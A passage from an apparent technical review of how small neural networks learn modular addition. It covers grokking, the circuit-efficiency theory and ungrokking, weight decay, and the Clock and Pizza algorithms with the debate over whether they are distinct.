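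The same thing seems to happen in modular addition. Musat simulated a network with p = 37 in which the output weights always took their best values, so the training loss was exactly zero from the first step. Test accuracy was no better than guessing for 500 steps and reached 100% after about 2,000. The circles of the Clock also appeared in the embedding.

The proof assumes squared error, a smooth activation, and a vanishingly small learning rate and weight decay. It doesn't cover cross-entropy, which never reaches zero. In Musat's limit, the slide's speed is proportional to weight decay, so halving the decay would double the time it takes. For networks with much stronger decay, Kataria's exponent implies that halving it would increase the time by a factor of only about 1.6.

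Cleanup stops when no nearby setting of the weights fits the data with smaller weights. In the two-weight example, the network has reached the general rule by then, but a larger network could stop at a mixture of mechanisms.

### When a mixture costs less than the rule

In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) proposed a model that shows how cleanup can stop short. In the model, a general circuit and a memorizing circuit both fit the training data. One circuit is more efficient than another if it produces larger logits with weights of the same size, and the general circuit is more efficient once the training set is large enough.

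The two circuits have strengths $w_G$ and $w_M$. Each adds its strength to the logit of the right answer on every training pair, so the total training logit is $W = w_G + w_M$. At strength 1, the circuits need weights of norm $P_G$ and $P_M$, where the norm is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The circuit with the lower norm at strength 1 is more efficient.

Raising a circuit's strength to w raises its norm to $w^{1/\kappa}P$. The number κ describes how quickly logits grow with weights: multiplying all of a circuit's weights by c multiplies its logits by $c^\kappa$. Weight decay of strength α then adds this penalty to the loss:

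$$\frac{\alpha}{2}\left(P_G^2\, w_G^{2/\kappa} + P_M^2\, w_M^{2/\kappa}\right)$$

The cross-entropy loss on the training set depends only on W. For any fixed W, the best mixture is simply the one with the lowest penalty. Suppose a little strength moves from one circuit to the other while W stays the same. At the best mixture this cannot lower the penalty, so a little extra strength must cost the same in both circuits:

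$$P_G^2\, w_G^{2/\kappa - 1} = P_M^2\, w_M^{2/\kappa - 1}$$

Rearranging gives

$$\frac{w_G}{w_M} = \left(\frac{P_M}{P_G}\right)^{2/(2/\kappa - 1)}$$

This holds when κ is below 2. It agrees with the theorem Varma and colleagues prove for any number of circuits, in which each circuit's strength is proportional to $P^{-2\kappa/(2-\kappa)}$.

If κ = 1 and memorization needs twice the norm of the rule ($P_G = 1$ and $P_M = 2$), the exponent is 2 and the ratio is 2², or 4 to 1. With a total logit of 10, the possible splits compare as follows.

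| Strength of rule | Strength of memory | Penalty, in units of α/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 100 |
| 8 | 2 | 64 + 16 = 80 |
| 5 | 5 | 25 + 100 = 125 |

The mixture has a 20% lower penalty than the pure rule, even though memorization is the less efficient circuit. The penalty grows with the square of each circuit's strength, so weakening the rule slightly from full strength lowers the penalty much more than adding a little memorization raises it.

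Weight decay multiplies the whole penalty, so α drops out of the ratio. Stronger decay reduces W and shrinks both circuits together, leaving them at 4 to 1, so it will not clean up a network in this state. Stronger decay did remove stored answers in the wrong-label experiments, but the theorem doesn't apply there because it assumes that both circuits give the same logits on the training set, and with wrong labels they don't.

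Accuracy would also not reveal the leftover memory in this example. Varma and colleagues assume that on an unseen pair the memorizing circuit raises the logit of some wrong answer. The right answer then has a logit of 8, against 2 for the wrong one, so the network still chooses correctly. With 113 candidates, however, the loss would be about 0.039 on unseen pairs and 0.005 on training pairs, so comparing the losses would reveal the memory.

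When κ is 2 or more, the penalty for each extra unit of strength no longer rises as a circuit grows, and the total penalty is lowest when all the strength is in the more efficient circuit. The ratio rises steeply as κ approaches 2. With the same norms, it is 8 to 1 at κ = 1.2 and 64 to 1 at κ = 1.5.

### How far the model carries

Varma and colleagues took the form of κ from plain MLPs, where it equals the number of layers of weights. A network with one hidden layer has two layers of weights, so κ = 2. The networks above all have at least two, so on a literal reading a stable mixture should be impossible in networks like these.

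It is probably a mistake to read the model literally. Its penalty is a sum of two separate terms, which is right only if the circuits share no weights. In real networks they share embeddings and often neurons. If a network strengthened its memories by changing only its output weights, for example, the logits would grow in direct proportion to those weights, as they do when κ = 1. Varma and colleagues offer the model as a check on their explanation, not as a source of numerical predictions, and they say their theory doesn't determine whether a mixture of circuits or only one will appear.

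The theorem also describes the best possible end point, which training may not reach. When κ is above 2, the first bit of strength in a new circuit carries the largest penalty, so a network that only memorizes can sit in a local minimum that is hard to leave, with a higher total loss than the rule. Leftover memories could then remain stable even though they are not optimal.

The model's explanation of why grokking happens late is better supported. In a simulation with κ = 1.2 and the norms above, Varma and colleagues made the general circuit slower to learn. It did not grow noticeably until around step 2,500, and then it replaced most of the memorization. When they made the general circuit less efficient than memorization, the test loss never fell. When both circuits learned at the same speed, the test loss fell at the same time as the training loss. These simulations used two fixed lookup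 tables with adjustable strengths, so they show that a slower but more efficient general circuit is enough to produce grokking, but not that real networks work this way.

### The critical amount of data

The theory predicts that, in real networks, $P_G$ stays constant as training examples are added while $P_M$ grows, because only the memorizing circuit has more to store. The two are equal at some critical dataset size, and the rule is more efficient than memorization only above it.

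Varma and colleagues tested this on one-layer transformers with p = 113. They trained some networks on completely random labels, so that these would only memorize, and others on large training sets, so that these would run almost purely on the rule. In the second group, they checked that the waves of the Clock made up more than 95% of the size of the logits. They then compared weight norms across runs with similar logits. As predicted, the norm rose with the size of the training set in the memorizing networks and stayed flat in the networks that used the rule.

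The result varied a lot with the random starting weights. Some memorizing networks were more efficient than some generalizing ones, and Varma and colleagues suggest that different key frequencies may make one Clock more efficient than another. Random labels may also make memorization look less efficient than it is, since a network that memorizes correct answers can store a + b and b + a together.

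### Taking data away

If the amount of data determines which circuit is more efficient, training a grokked network on less data should bring memorization back. Varma and colleagues call this *ungrokking*. They trained networks on the full table of 12,769 pairs until every answer was right, then continued training on a small subset of them.

With a small enough subset, test accuracy fell from 100% to nearly zero, while accuracy on the subset stayed perfect. Neural networks often forget old skills when they train on new material, but these networks were given nothing new. The drop was also sharp, with only a narrow range of subset sizes giving middling test accuracy. The researchers saw ungrokking on many other arithmetic and permutation tasks.

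The theory's most distinctive prediction is that the critical size should not depend on the strength of weight decay, α, because α drops out of the comparison between the circuits. In the ungrokking experiments, the curves of test accuracy against subset size were almost identical for different strengths of weight decay. This is good evidence for the theory, since stronger decay might easily have been expected to protect the rule.

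The theory fits less well with some results from networks trained from scratch. Nanda and colleagues' p = 53 networks generalized only with the stronger weight decay, and Kataria's sweep shows a similar dependence on weight decay. Both results are consistent with the theory if weaker decay only slows the change and the runs were too short, but neither experiment tested that.

The solution a network settles on also depends on its starting weights. Networks that began from the general rule settled at about 70% test accuracy with 800 to 1,000 training pairs, whereas a network that began from random weights needed about 2,000 for a similar score. Varma and colleagues compared the two kinds of start on small training sets and found that the networks that began from the rule always ended with the lower training loss, so the networks trained from scratch had not found the best solution available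 to them. They conclude that a single critical size is an oversimplification.

The ungrokking runs also provided a measure of the balance between the circuits, which compares the part of the correct logit that comes from waves with everything else. As the training set grew, this ratio rose smoothly across six orders of magnitude. The model predicts a smooth change for κ below 2, and this result is the best evidence that real networks can settle into mixtures. But the measure counts whatever the waves don't explain as memory, and it attributes part of the memorizing circuit's output to the waves when both favor the same answer. The six orders of magnitude are therefore only a rough guide to how much memory was present.

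### Stuck halfway

Near the critical size, where the two circuits are about equally efficient, a network trained from scratch might learn comparable amounts of both. It would fit the training set and then, after a delay, improve to a middling test accuracy. Varma and colleagues call this *semi-grokking*.

They expected semi-grokking to be hard to find, because the critical size differs from one random start to the next and a small change in the balance has a large effect on accuracy. So they trained 200 transformers, ten at each of 20 training set sizes between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs (12% to 16% of the table). At least six had clearly semi-grokked by the end. Their main example reached a test accuracy of 83%.

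It is uncertain whether these six are stable. Many other runs stayed at a middling accuracy for millions of epochs and then generalized fully. In one, with 1,532 training pairs, test accuracy rose to about 55% after 8 million epochs and stayed there for another 10 million, before the weight norm suddenly dropped and accuracy went to 100%. Varma and colleagues think training had found a more efficient version of the general circuit, and they guess many of the semi-grokked networks would also have generalized fully with more training.

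A plateau of 10 million epochs therefore does not establish that a mixture is permanent. Kataria's formula, which covers training shares of 30% and above, also greatly underestimates the wait at 12%. According to the formula, going from 30% of the table to 12% should multiply the wait by about 6.5. Nanda and colleagues' transformer, which had the same design and weight decay as these models, finished its cleanup at epoch 14,000 with 30% of the table, so the formula would give around 90,000 epochs at 12%. The run with 1,532 pairs, which is 12% of the table, took 18 million.

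### Does cleanup need explicit regularization?

The two-circuit model depends entirely on weight decay, but researchers disagree about whether grokking requires it. The transformers of Nanda and colleagues needed some form of it. The MLPs of Doshi and colleagues generalized with no explicit regularization, though they used a squaring activation and were trained with squared error instead of cross-entropy.

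Weight decay can matter as well as the choice of loss. *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (Tian, 2025) analyzes two-layer networks with squared error. In its experiments on addition modulo 71, networks grokked with a weight decay of 0.0002 and failed to grok with no weight decay. Yet Tian argues that weight decay is sufficient for grokking but not necessary. The output layer can quickly fit the training set using the hidden layer's random features, which leaves little error to drive improvement in those features. Weight decay keeps the fit slightly imperfect, so a useful error signal still reaches the hidden layer.

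Other methods can have the same effect. In work on numerical stability that Tian cites, Prieto and colleagues (2025) replaced the exponential used to convert logits to probabilities with a function that grows more slowly. In Tian's view, this delays the perfect fit and gives the hidden layer more time to learn. He gives a similar explanation for earlier reports of grokking without regularization, including one by Andrey Gromov that used a large initial learning rate.

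Varma and colleagues say the biggest limitation of their explanation is that it relies on weight decay. They suggest that ordinary training has some built-in tendency toward small weights, which adds to the effect of weight decay and explains why grokking is slow but possible without weight decay.

Part of the disagreement comes from conflating forming a general rule with removing memories. Networks can clearly form a general rule without explicit regularization, but they may not remove their memories without it. The unregularized network of Doshi and colleagues kept nearly all of the wrong labels it had memorized. Training on correct labels is a less demanding test, but even then, high accuracy on unseen pairs wouldn't show that the memories were gone. Under cross-entropy, the rule can keep growing until it outweighs the memories, which raises test accuracy without removing them.

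### Is efficiency the cause?

Tian's analysis also bears on whether efficiency explains which solution a network ends up with. He presents it as a foundation for Varma and colleagues' hypothesis, but it replaces their two competing circuits with a description of what each neuron learns.

After the output layer has fitted the data, each hidden neuron at first learns independently. Tian showed that its weights **w** change so as to increase a quantity he calls energy:

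$$\mathcal{E}(\mathbf{w}) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \tilde{Y}^{\top}\sigma(X\mathbf{w})\rVert^2$$

Here X holds the training inputs, σ is the activation function, σ(X**w**) lists the neuron's output on each example, and Ỹ holds the correct answers minus their average. The energy is high when the neuron's output varies in step with the answers. Each neuron's weights move toward a nearby local maximum of the energy.

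For modular addition with a squaring activation, trained on the full table, Tian proved that every peak is a wave of a single frequency when the modulus p is odd. With only part of the table, these peaks survive if the number of training pairs is at least on the order of p log p. Because the table has p² entries, the share needed falls as p grows, and his experiments match this. Varma and colleagues predicted that a critical training set size exists but had no formula for it. With too little data, the landscape changes and memorizing peaks appear. Tian proved this only for the extreme case where all training pairs have the same answer, so the evidence for ordinary small training sets is experimental.

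Around the critical size, general and memorizing peaks can exist together, and the learning rate affects which ones the neurons reach. Tian trained networks with p = 127 on 3,225 pairs, or 20% of the table. The networks learned waves at learning rates of 0.001 and 0.002, but at 0.005 they learned memorizing solutions, which had much higher energy. Comparing weight norms alone does not predict this difference, because the comparison does not include the learning rate.

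On this account, "memorization" covers two things. The first, which appears before grokking, is an output layer fitted to random features. It should fade as the hidden neurons learn better features, so any that remains is a sign of unfinished training. The second is hidden neurons that have reached a memorizing peak. Longer training would not move them off it, and Tian's results suggest that more data, or a smaller learning rate from the start, would work better.

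## Clock and Pizza: how width and attention affect the algorithm learned

A network can also learn a different general rule instead of the tidy solution. The Clock needs multiplication, which attention heads can do. Zhong and colleagues prevented a transformer's heads from multiplying by fixing the attention weights at a constant value, so that each head carried the same mixture of a and b whatever the two numbers were. The network still learned addition modulo 59 perfectly, using the Pizza, which is named for working with points inside the circle instead of on its edge.

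The two example networks are one-layer transformers with 128-dimensional embeddings. Model A has constant attention, which makes it equivalent to an MLP that receives the sum of the two embeddings. Model B has ordinary attention. Both were trained on 80% of the 3,481 input pairs.

### Adding by averaging

**Step 1: place the inputs on the circle.** As in the Clock, the number $a$ sits at the angle $w_k a$ and $b$ at $w_k b$.

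**Step 2: take the midpoint.** Averaging the coordinates of the two points gives

$$\cos\left(\frac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right)\left(\cos\frac{w_k(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w_k(a+b)}{2}\right)$$

The midpoint therefore lies on a line through the center, at half the angle of a + b. Its distance from the center depends on how far apart a and b are. When the factor in front is negative, the midpoint is on the opposite side of the center.

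**Step 3: double the angle.** If t is the direction of the midpoint, then 2t is the direction of a + b. Doubling also removes the ambiguity from step 2, because an extra 180° becomes a full turn. The network can double the angle with absolute values:

$$|\cos t| - |\sin t| \approx \cos 2t$$

The two sides agree exactly at every multiple of 45° and never differ by more than about 0.17. The same formula with t shifted by 45° gives sin 2t. Absolute values are easy for a network with the usual activation, since one neuron can pass on x when it is positive and another can pass on −x. (The squaring networks of Doshi and colleagues have an exact version available, cos²t − sin²t = cos 2t.)

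**Step 4: compare with every candidate answer.** This works as in the Clock, and the logits come out as

$$\text{logit}(c) \approx \left|\cos\left(\frac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right)\right| \cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

The second factor is the Clock's formula. The first factor is new and makes the size of the logits depend on the distance between the inputs.

In the clock-face example of 10 + 3, the midpoint between the positions of the two numbers is 0.26 of the way from the center to the edge, in the direction 15°. Doubling this angle exactly would give 30°, the position of 1. The absolute-value formula gives about 27°, which is still closest to 1.

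Zhong and colleagues proved that the extra factor doesn't depend on the details of the circuit. Any weighted sum of the two points' coordinates that treats a and b alike equals $\cos(w_k(a-b)/2)$ times a term that depends only on a + b. They therefore identify the Pizza by the pattern in its logits rather than by a particular arrangement of neurons.

### Numbers on opposite sides of the circle

The Pizza algorithm fails when its two inputs are opposite each other on the circle. On a 12-hour dial, the midpoint between 1 and 7 is the center, and so is the midpoint between 2 and 8. The first pair should give 8 and the second 10, but a midpoint at the center has no direction, so every candidate answer gets a logit of zero. The Clock algorithm avoids this problem because it adds the angles.

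With an odd modulus, no two inputs are exactly opposite on the circle, but some are nearly opposite. For p = 59 and k = 1, the logit of the correct answer depends on a − b as follows.

| Difference between a and b | Logit, as a share of full size |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 10 | 86% |
| 20 | 48% |
| 25 | 24% |
| 29 | 2.7% |

At any single frequency, the logit is below a tenth of its full size for four of the 59 possible differences, or about 7% of all pairs. The gap between the right answer and its neighbors shrinks in the same proportion, so a little noise elsewhere in the network can change the prediction.

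The frequency determines which differences are weak. A pair 29 apart gets almost none of the full logit at k = 1 but 44% of it at k = 17. A Pizza network can therefore compensate for pairs that are weak at one frequency by running several copies at different frequencies.

### How neurons double an angle

To test whether a trained network doubles angles, Zhong and colleagues examined the weights of an MLP with two hidden layers and no attention. For one of its circles, 44 hidden neurons did the doubling. As the midpoint moved once around the center, their combined output closely followed a wave with two full cycles. Most hidden neurons were used for only one circle, so the computations for different circles barely interfered with one another.

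It takes only four absolute values to carry out step 3, so 44 neurons may seem excessive. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, explain what a larger number does. Each neuron responds most strongly to midpoints in one direction, φ, and its output weights favor candidate answers at the angle 2φ. If the neurons' directions cover the circle evenly, adding up their contributions approximates an integral:

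$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \text{ReLU}(\cos(t-\varphi))\,\cos(w_k c - 2\varphi)\,d\varphi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos(2t - w_k c)$$

ReLU, the usual activation, turns negative numbers into zero. Since 2t is the angle of a + b, the right-hand side is the Clock's formula again. Multiplying it by the midpoint's distance from the center gives the Pizza's logits.

Yip and colleagues tested this on constant-attention transformers with p = 59. In their main network, the sum over neurons differed from the integral by only 3% to 5% at each of the four key frequencies. Of 151 networks, 100 had the same strongest frequency on the input and output sides of every neuron, and in 78 of those the output angle was close to double the input angle at every key frequency.

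The network's overall logits were more surprising. They fit the Clock formula better than the Pizza formula, with an R² of 0.98 against 0.86 (an R² of 1 is a perfect fit). To find out why, Yip and colleagues split ReLU into two halves, using the fact that ReLU(x) is half of |x| plus half of x. The contribution from the |x| half fit the Pizza at 0.99 and the Clock at 0.85, so the neurons did compute a Pizza. The other half carried a correction. Most neurons also responded weakly to a second wave at twice their main frequency, which added a term proportional to

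$$-\cos(w_k(a-b))\,\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

This term raises the right answer's logit when a and b are on opposite sides of the circle, where the Pizza is weakest, and lowers it when they are close together, where the Pizza is strongest. The right answer's total logit is then nearly the same for every pair, as in a Clock. A network's final logits can therefore look like a Clock's even though it never multiplies its inputs.

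Wider Pizza networks may rely less on this correction. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) trained networks with hidden layers of 512 to more than 16,000 neurons, and the secondary waves were weaker in networks with wider layers. Yip and colleagues' networks had 512 neurons, the narrow end of that range.

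### Two ways to tell the algorithms apart

Reading weights is too slow for hundreds of networks, so Zhong and colleagues defined two measures that a program can compute.

**Gradient symmetricity** compares how the two inputs affect a logit. The gradient of a logit with respect to the embedding of a is the direction in which a small change to that embedding would raise the logit fastest. If the network adds the two embeddings before doing anything else, a small change to either one has the same effect, so the two gradients match. If it multiplies them, the effect of changing one depends on the other. The measure is the average cosine similarity of the two gradients, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular:

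$$s_g = \underset{a,b,c}{\text{mean}}\ \frac{\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{v}}{\lVert\mathbf{u}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert}$$

Here **u** and **v** are the gradients of candidate c's logit with respect to the embeddings of a and b, and the mean is over a random sample of 100 combinations of a, b and c.

**Distance irrelevance** uses only the logit of the correct answer, $L_{a,b}$. It asks how much this logit still varies among pairs with the same difference d, compared with how much it varies overall:

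$$q = \frac{\frac{1}{p}\sum_d \text{std}_i(L_{i,i+d})}{\text{std}_{i,j}(L_{i,j})}$$

where std is the standard deviation. In an exact Pizza, the difference between the inputs fixes the correct logit, so nothing varies within a group and q is 0. A value near 1 means the difference between the inputs explains almost none of the variation.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | constant | ordinary |
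| Gradient symmetricity | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Algorithm | Pizza | Clock |

A third check supports the label for Model A. Zhong and colleagues reduced its embedding to one circle at a time and compared all the resulting logits with each formula. For the three main circles, the Pizza formula explained 99.2% to 99.3% of the variation, and the Clock formula about 75%. Because the two formulas share a factor, the Clock formula would explain about 80% of the variation even in a model that followed the Pizza formula exactly, so the 75% doesn't mean that Model A is three-quarters Clock.

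Model B fits its type less closely. By the definition above, an exact Clock would have an average gradient symmetricity of zero, because the similarity of its two gradients is a wave in a − b that averages to zero over all pairs. Model B's average of 33% suggests that part of its computation treats the two inputs alike.

Distance irrelevance also has a problem with Clock networks. In an exact Clock, the correct logit is the same for every pair, so the formula divides zero by zero. A real Clock network's score therefore depends on its imperfections. When Zhong and colleagues isolated Model B's circles, the correct logits varied with a + b, which the Clock formula does not predict. They attributed this to an imprecise final step. If a Clock network's imperfections depended on a − b instead, it could score like a Pizza even though the variation was tiny.

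When gradient symmetricity and distance irrelevance disagree, Zhong and colleagues rely on distance irrelevance, which is typically between 0 and 0.4 for Pizzas and between 0.4 and 1 for Clocks. They use gradient symmetricity mainly to rule out a Clock. Later measurements suggest that distance irrelevance is the weaker guide. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) recomputed both measures on a large set of trained networks, using every combination of a, b and c instead of only 100. Networks with constant attention overlapped substantially with networks with ordinary attention, and neither measure separated every case. On a standard measure of the distance between two distributions, the groups were 0.78 apart in gradient symmetricity and only 0.21 apart in distance irrelevance. A score on either measure is therefore good evidence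 only near the extremes. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also argue that the two architectures run a single algorithm.

### Turning attention up and down

Models A and B are two ends of a scale. To study the networks in between, Zhong and colleagues introduced an attention rate α, which mixes a head's ordinary attention weights M with a matrix J in which every weight is 1:

$$M' = \alpha M + (1-\alpha) J$$

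At α = 0 attention is constant, and at α = 1 it is ordinary. They ran three sweeps, drawing α at random between 0 and 1 each time:

- one-layer transformers of width 128
- one-layer transformers with widths from 32 to 512
- transformers with two, three and four layers, all of width 128

The analysis includes only runs that reached 100% accuracy on the unseen pairs, as most did. The main plots also leave out networks without circular embeddings.

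At width 128, networks with a low attention rate mostly learned the Pizza and those with a high rate mostly learned the Clock. The attention rate above which most networks learned the Clock rose almost linearly with width, so two networks with the same attention rate can learn different algorithms if their widths differ.

Zhong and colleagues explain this shift by comparing how much attention and the ordinary layers gain from extra width. Each attention weight is a single number at any width, so widening the network adds little to attention's ability to multiply. The ordinary layers become more capable because they work on longer lists of values. In a wide network they dominate unless attention is strong, and the network tends to learn the Pizza algorithm.

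This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. "Width" here means the length of the embedding, and the size of each head and the number of MLP neurons grow in proportion to it. Widening only the MLP would better test whether stronger ordinary layers cause the shift.

If the boundary keeps rising with width beyond the range of the sweep, a wide enough network should be able to learn the Pizza even with ordinary attention. Zhong and colleagues trained transformers of width 1,024 at α = 1, and after several tries they obtained one that was a clear Pizza by their criteria, with circular embeddings, a gradient symmetricity of 0.995 and a distance irrelevance of 0.156. One success after several attempts doesn't establish how often this happens, but it means that a network with working attention heads may learn an algorithm that doesn't use multiplication.

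The pattern persisted with a smoother activation function, an equals sign added to the input, or separate embeddings for the first and second numbers.

Attention moves a network away from the Pizza, but how the network combines its inputs before the first activation function also matters. Adding them with equal weights pushes it toward the Pizza. When Zhong and colleagues added the two embeddings and passed the sum through an MLP without attention, two hidden layers gave more Pizza-like results than one. When they instead concatenated the embeddings, so that a and b had their own input weights, a network with one hidden layer usually had very high distance irrelevance, as a Clock does. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found the same contrast between adding and concatenating, with the two kinds of MLP near opposite ends of both measures.

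### Most of the networks had no clean circles

The map of Clocks and Pizzas covers only networks with circular embeddings, which were a minority in the sweeps. Among transformers that solved the task, 34.31% of those with one layer had circular embeddings, compared with 9.95% with two layers, 11.55% with three and 6.08% with four. The sweeps therefore provide much less evidence about how depth affects whether a network learns Clock or Pizza than about the effects of width and attention.

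Zhong and colleagues sorted the networks by *circularity*. They took the four directions in which the embeddings varied most (the first four principal components), measured how much of the variation in each a single wave could account for, and averaged the results. A network counted as circular if it scored at least 99.5%. Models A and B both scored about 99.8%.

The embeddings of some rejected networks formed a line. Others formed looping three-dimensional shapes like Lissajous curves, which come from plotting waves of different frequencies against each other. Zhong and colleagues left these networks for later study, though they note that non-circular networks also appeared at low attention rates and that some of them still had Pizza-like scores.

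McCracken and colleagues offer an explanation for the loops. They worked out the frequency of each principal component in a network trained on addition modulo 91. Two components with the same frequency made a circle when plotted together, and two with different frequencies made a loop. A network could therefore contain circles that would not show up in a plot of two components with different frequencies.

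That explains the shapes in the plots, and McCracken and colleagues consider the puzzle solved, but it doesn't fully explain the 34%. The circularity score rates each component separately, so a network whose components were pure waves of different frequencies would still score 100%. A low score requires components that each mix several frequencies. This could happen if two circles are almost equally strong, because principal component analysis may then blend them. It could also happen if neurons use several related frequencies at once, as McCracken and colleagues found in about a quarter of their runs at that modulus. In both cases, the network might be running a familiar algorithm with an unfamiliar embedding. The 99.5% threshold is also strict, so "non-circular" may include networks that are only slightly impure. The share of non-circular networks that use a different algorithm is unknown.

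### Networks that might run both

A hybrid network would use the Clock algorithm for some of its frequencies and the Pizza algorithm for others. This would be a distinct kind of coexistence, because the network would contain two general algorithms and no memorized answers.

Zhong and colleagues suggest that some networks may combine Clock and Pizza, because their measures changed continuously across the boundary between the two. They argue that one wouldn't expect intermediate scores if every network used only one algorithm. However, they don't reverse-engineer a hybrid network. McCracken and colleagues later cite the work as having shown both circuits in one network, which is a stronger claim than the original paper makes. Zhong and colleagues did demonstrate several copies of one algorithm running in parallel.

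Intermediate scores could also arise because a network blends the two methods within a single frequency, and there is some direct evidence for this. In networks with ordinary attention, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found first-layer neurons that combined the sum of a wave in a and a wave in b, as in the Pizza, with a same-frequency wave in a + b, which requires multiplication. They conclude that attention in these networks multiplies too weakly for all the neurons to work by multiplication.

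The main network of Nanda and colleagues is weak evidence for true hybrids, because its attention heads multiplied waves at only two of the five key frequencies. The other three frequencies could be closer to Pizzas, but showing that would require checking whether their logits shrink when a and b are on opposite sides of the circle.

Isolating each circle in turn and fitting both formulas to its logits, as Zhong and colleagues did for Model A, would show whether networks near the boundary are hybrids or blends. In a hybrid, some circles would fit the Clock formula and others the Pizza formula, while in a blend every circle would fall somewhere between the two. Until someone runs this test, the evidence for hybrids is weak.

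### Regularization and training time

Zhong and colleagues varied the architecture and the random starting weights in their sweeps but kept weight decay at 2 and training at 20,000 epochs. The Pizza appeared even though this was twice the weight decay that was enough for cleanup in Nanda and colleagues' main network. Although weight decay affects how much memorization remains, the sweeps give no support for the idea that the Pizza is a rough solution that stronger weight decay would turn into a Clock.

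Pizza also appears with much weaker weight decay. Yip and colleagues used a weight decay of 0.01, two hundred times smaller, and their constant-attention networks still doubled the angle of a midpoint. McCracken and colleagues tested a grid of ten learning rates and a wide range of weight decays, all 0.001 or less, with ten random starts for each combination. Across much of the grid, they could replace the neurons with fitted waves without losing any accuracy, under both constant and ordinary attention. First-layer neurons took the same form under both, so this result shows that weight decay doesn't change the neurons' form, but it is little evidence about whether weight decay affects the choice between Clock and Pizza.

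*Carrying over algorithm in transformers* (2024) reports a similar result on a different task, ordinary addition, which its networks learn to do by carrying the one. Six runs without weight decay still reached perfect accuracy and seemed to use the same carrying method as the regularized runs.

Regularization could still affect how closely a network resembles a Clock or a Pizza. The correction that made Yip and colleagues' networks resemble Clocks depends on weak secondary waves, which strong weight decay tends to remove. In Model A, trained with much stronger decay, comparable helper circles were still visible in the embedding but contributed little to the predictions. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that these circles were useful early in training and that weight decay later pruned them. If so, stronger decay would make a constant-attention network look more like a Pizza, the opposite of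 what the "rough solution" idea predicts. This comparison is only suggestive, because the two sets of networks also differed in other ways, including the length of training.

The evidence on training time comes from one transformer with ordinary attention. Zhong and colleagues saved its intermediate states and found a Pizza-like pattern in the logits early on, which gradually disappeared. If training had stopped early, the network could have been mistaken for a Pizza, though it later became a Clock. Training time doesn't explain the difference between the two algorithms in the sweeps, because every network there trained for the same number of epochs, but it could shift the boundary between them. Networks just on the Pizza side might become Clocks if they trained for longer or with a different weight decay. An experiment could test this by varying those two settings while holding width and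 attention rate fixed near the boundary.

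## Whether Clock and Pizza are two algorithms or one

Zhong and colleagues presented Clock and Pizza as two algorithms, but two papers from 2025 dispute this. McCracken and colleagues argue that all the networks they trained follow one abstract procedure. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, an overlapping group, go further and argue that networks with constant attention and networks with ordinary attention represent their inputs in the same shape. The two sides disagree partly about what happens inside the networks and partly about what makes two algorithms the same.

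### What could count as the same mechanism

The weaker test of equal outputs counts two circuits as the same algorithm if they predict the same answer for every pair of inputs. Any two networks with perfect accuracy pass, even if one has memorized the whole table. A stricter test compares the logits, ignoring overall scale. Ideal versions of Clock and Pizza differ on this test, because Clock gives the correct answer the same logit for every pair, while the logit Pizza gives it depends on how far apart the inputs are.

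**Equal intermediate representations.** Two networks match at a given layer if one linear map turns the first network's values into the second's and another turns them back. Sun and Toneva (2026) measure similarity this way in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*. With p = 59, an ideal Clock has only 59 distinct points after attention, all on a circle, because pairs with the same sum land on the same point. An ideal Pizza has midpoints scattered over a disc. The Clock's points no longer encode the difference a − b, so no map, linear or not, can turn them into the Pizza's.

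**Equal operations.** Two circuits match if their steps can be paired so that paired steps compute the same function and overwriting their results has the same effect in both circuits. The Clock multiplies coordinates of the two inputs, while the Pizza adds them and takes absolute values, so the two differ by this criterion too.

Under one criterion, two circuits count as the same algorithm if both carry out the same abstract procedure, a description that leaves some steps open. Sun and Toneva call two descriptions equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Whether two circuits count as the same depends on how detailed the descriptions are. "Output the remainder of a + b" describes every correct network, while a full list of weights describes only one.

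An experiment by Sun and Toneva shows that algorithms can be the same to different degrees. They hand-coded six ways for a transformer to check whether ten numbers are a reordering of 1 to 10, four by sorting and two by counting, and made 100 variants of each. Their similarity score is near 1 when the internal representations of two sets of variants are indistinguishable and near 0 when they are easy to tell apart. It averaged 0.43 among the sorting methods and 0.01 between sorting and counting methods. Whether the sorting methods are one algorithm or four therefore depends on how high a score one requires to call two methods the same.

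The ideal Clock and Pizza clearly differ in their logits, representations and operations. It is less clear whether trained networks match these ideals.

### Neurons that add two waves

Both 2025 papers start from an observation about the first layer of neurons after attention. Before the activation function, most neurons have values close to

$$N(a,b) = \cos(w_k a + \varphi) + \cos(w_k b + \psi)$$

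McCracken and colleagues call this a simple neuron. The fixed phases φ and ψ determine which values of a and b it responds to most strongly. The formula contains no wave in a + b, so a network of simple neurons has not yet multiplied its inputs.

The formula above can still be true of the neurons in which Nanda and colleagues found waves in a + b. They fitted each neuron's output, while the formula describes the input to its activation function. The activation function itself can create waves in a + b, as squaring does in the networks of Doshi and colleagues.

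Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues proved what a group of simple neurons with the same frequency can represent. If each neuron's two phases match, so that φ = ψ, its value is

$$(\cos w_k a + \cos w_k b)\cos\varphi - (\sin w_k a + \sin w_k b)\sin\varphi$$

The neurons may have different phases, but they all depend on the same two quantities in brackets. These are twice the coordinates of the midpoint, so the group represents a disc, as the Pizza does.

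If the two phases are independent, the group needs four quantities: the cosine and sine of $w_k a$ and the cosine and sine of $w_k b$. These put $a$ on one circle and $b$ on another, and together the two circles form a **torus**, the shape of a doughnut's surface. Adding the two cosines and the two sines maps the torus onto the disc, but no linear map can recover the four quantities from the two sums.

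The phases also affect the logits. This is easiest to calculate for squaring neurons. Suppose each neuron has the output weight $\cos(w_k c + \varphi + \psi)$ for candidate c, and the phases are spread evenly. Summing over many neurons gives, up to a constant factor,

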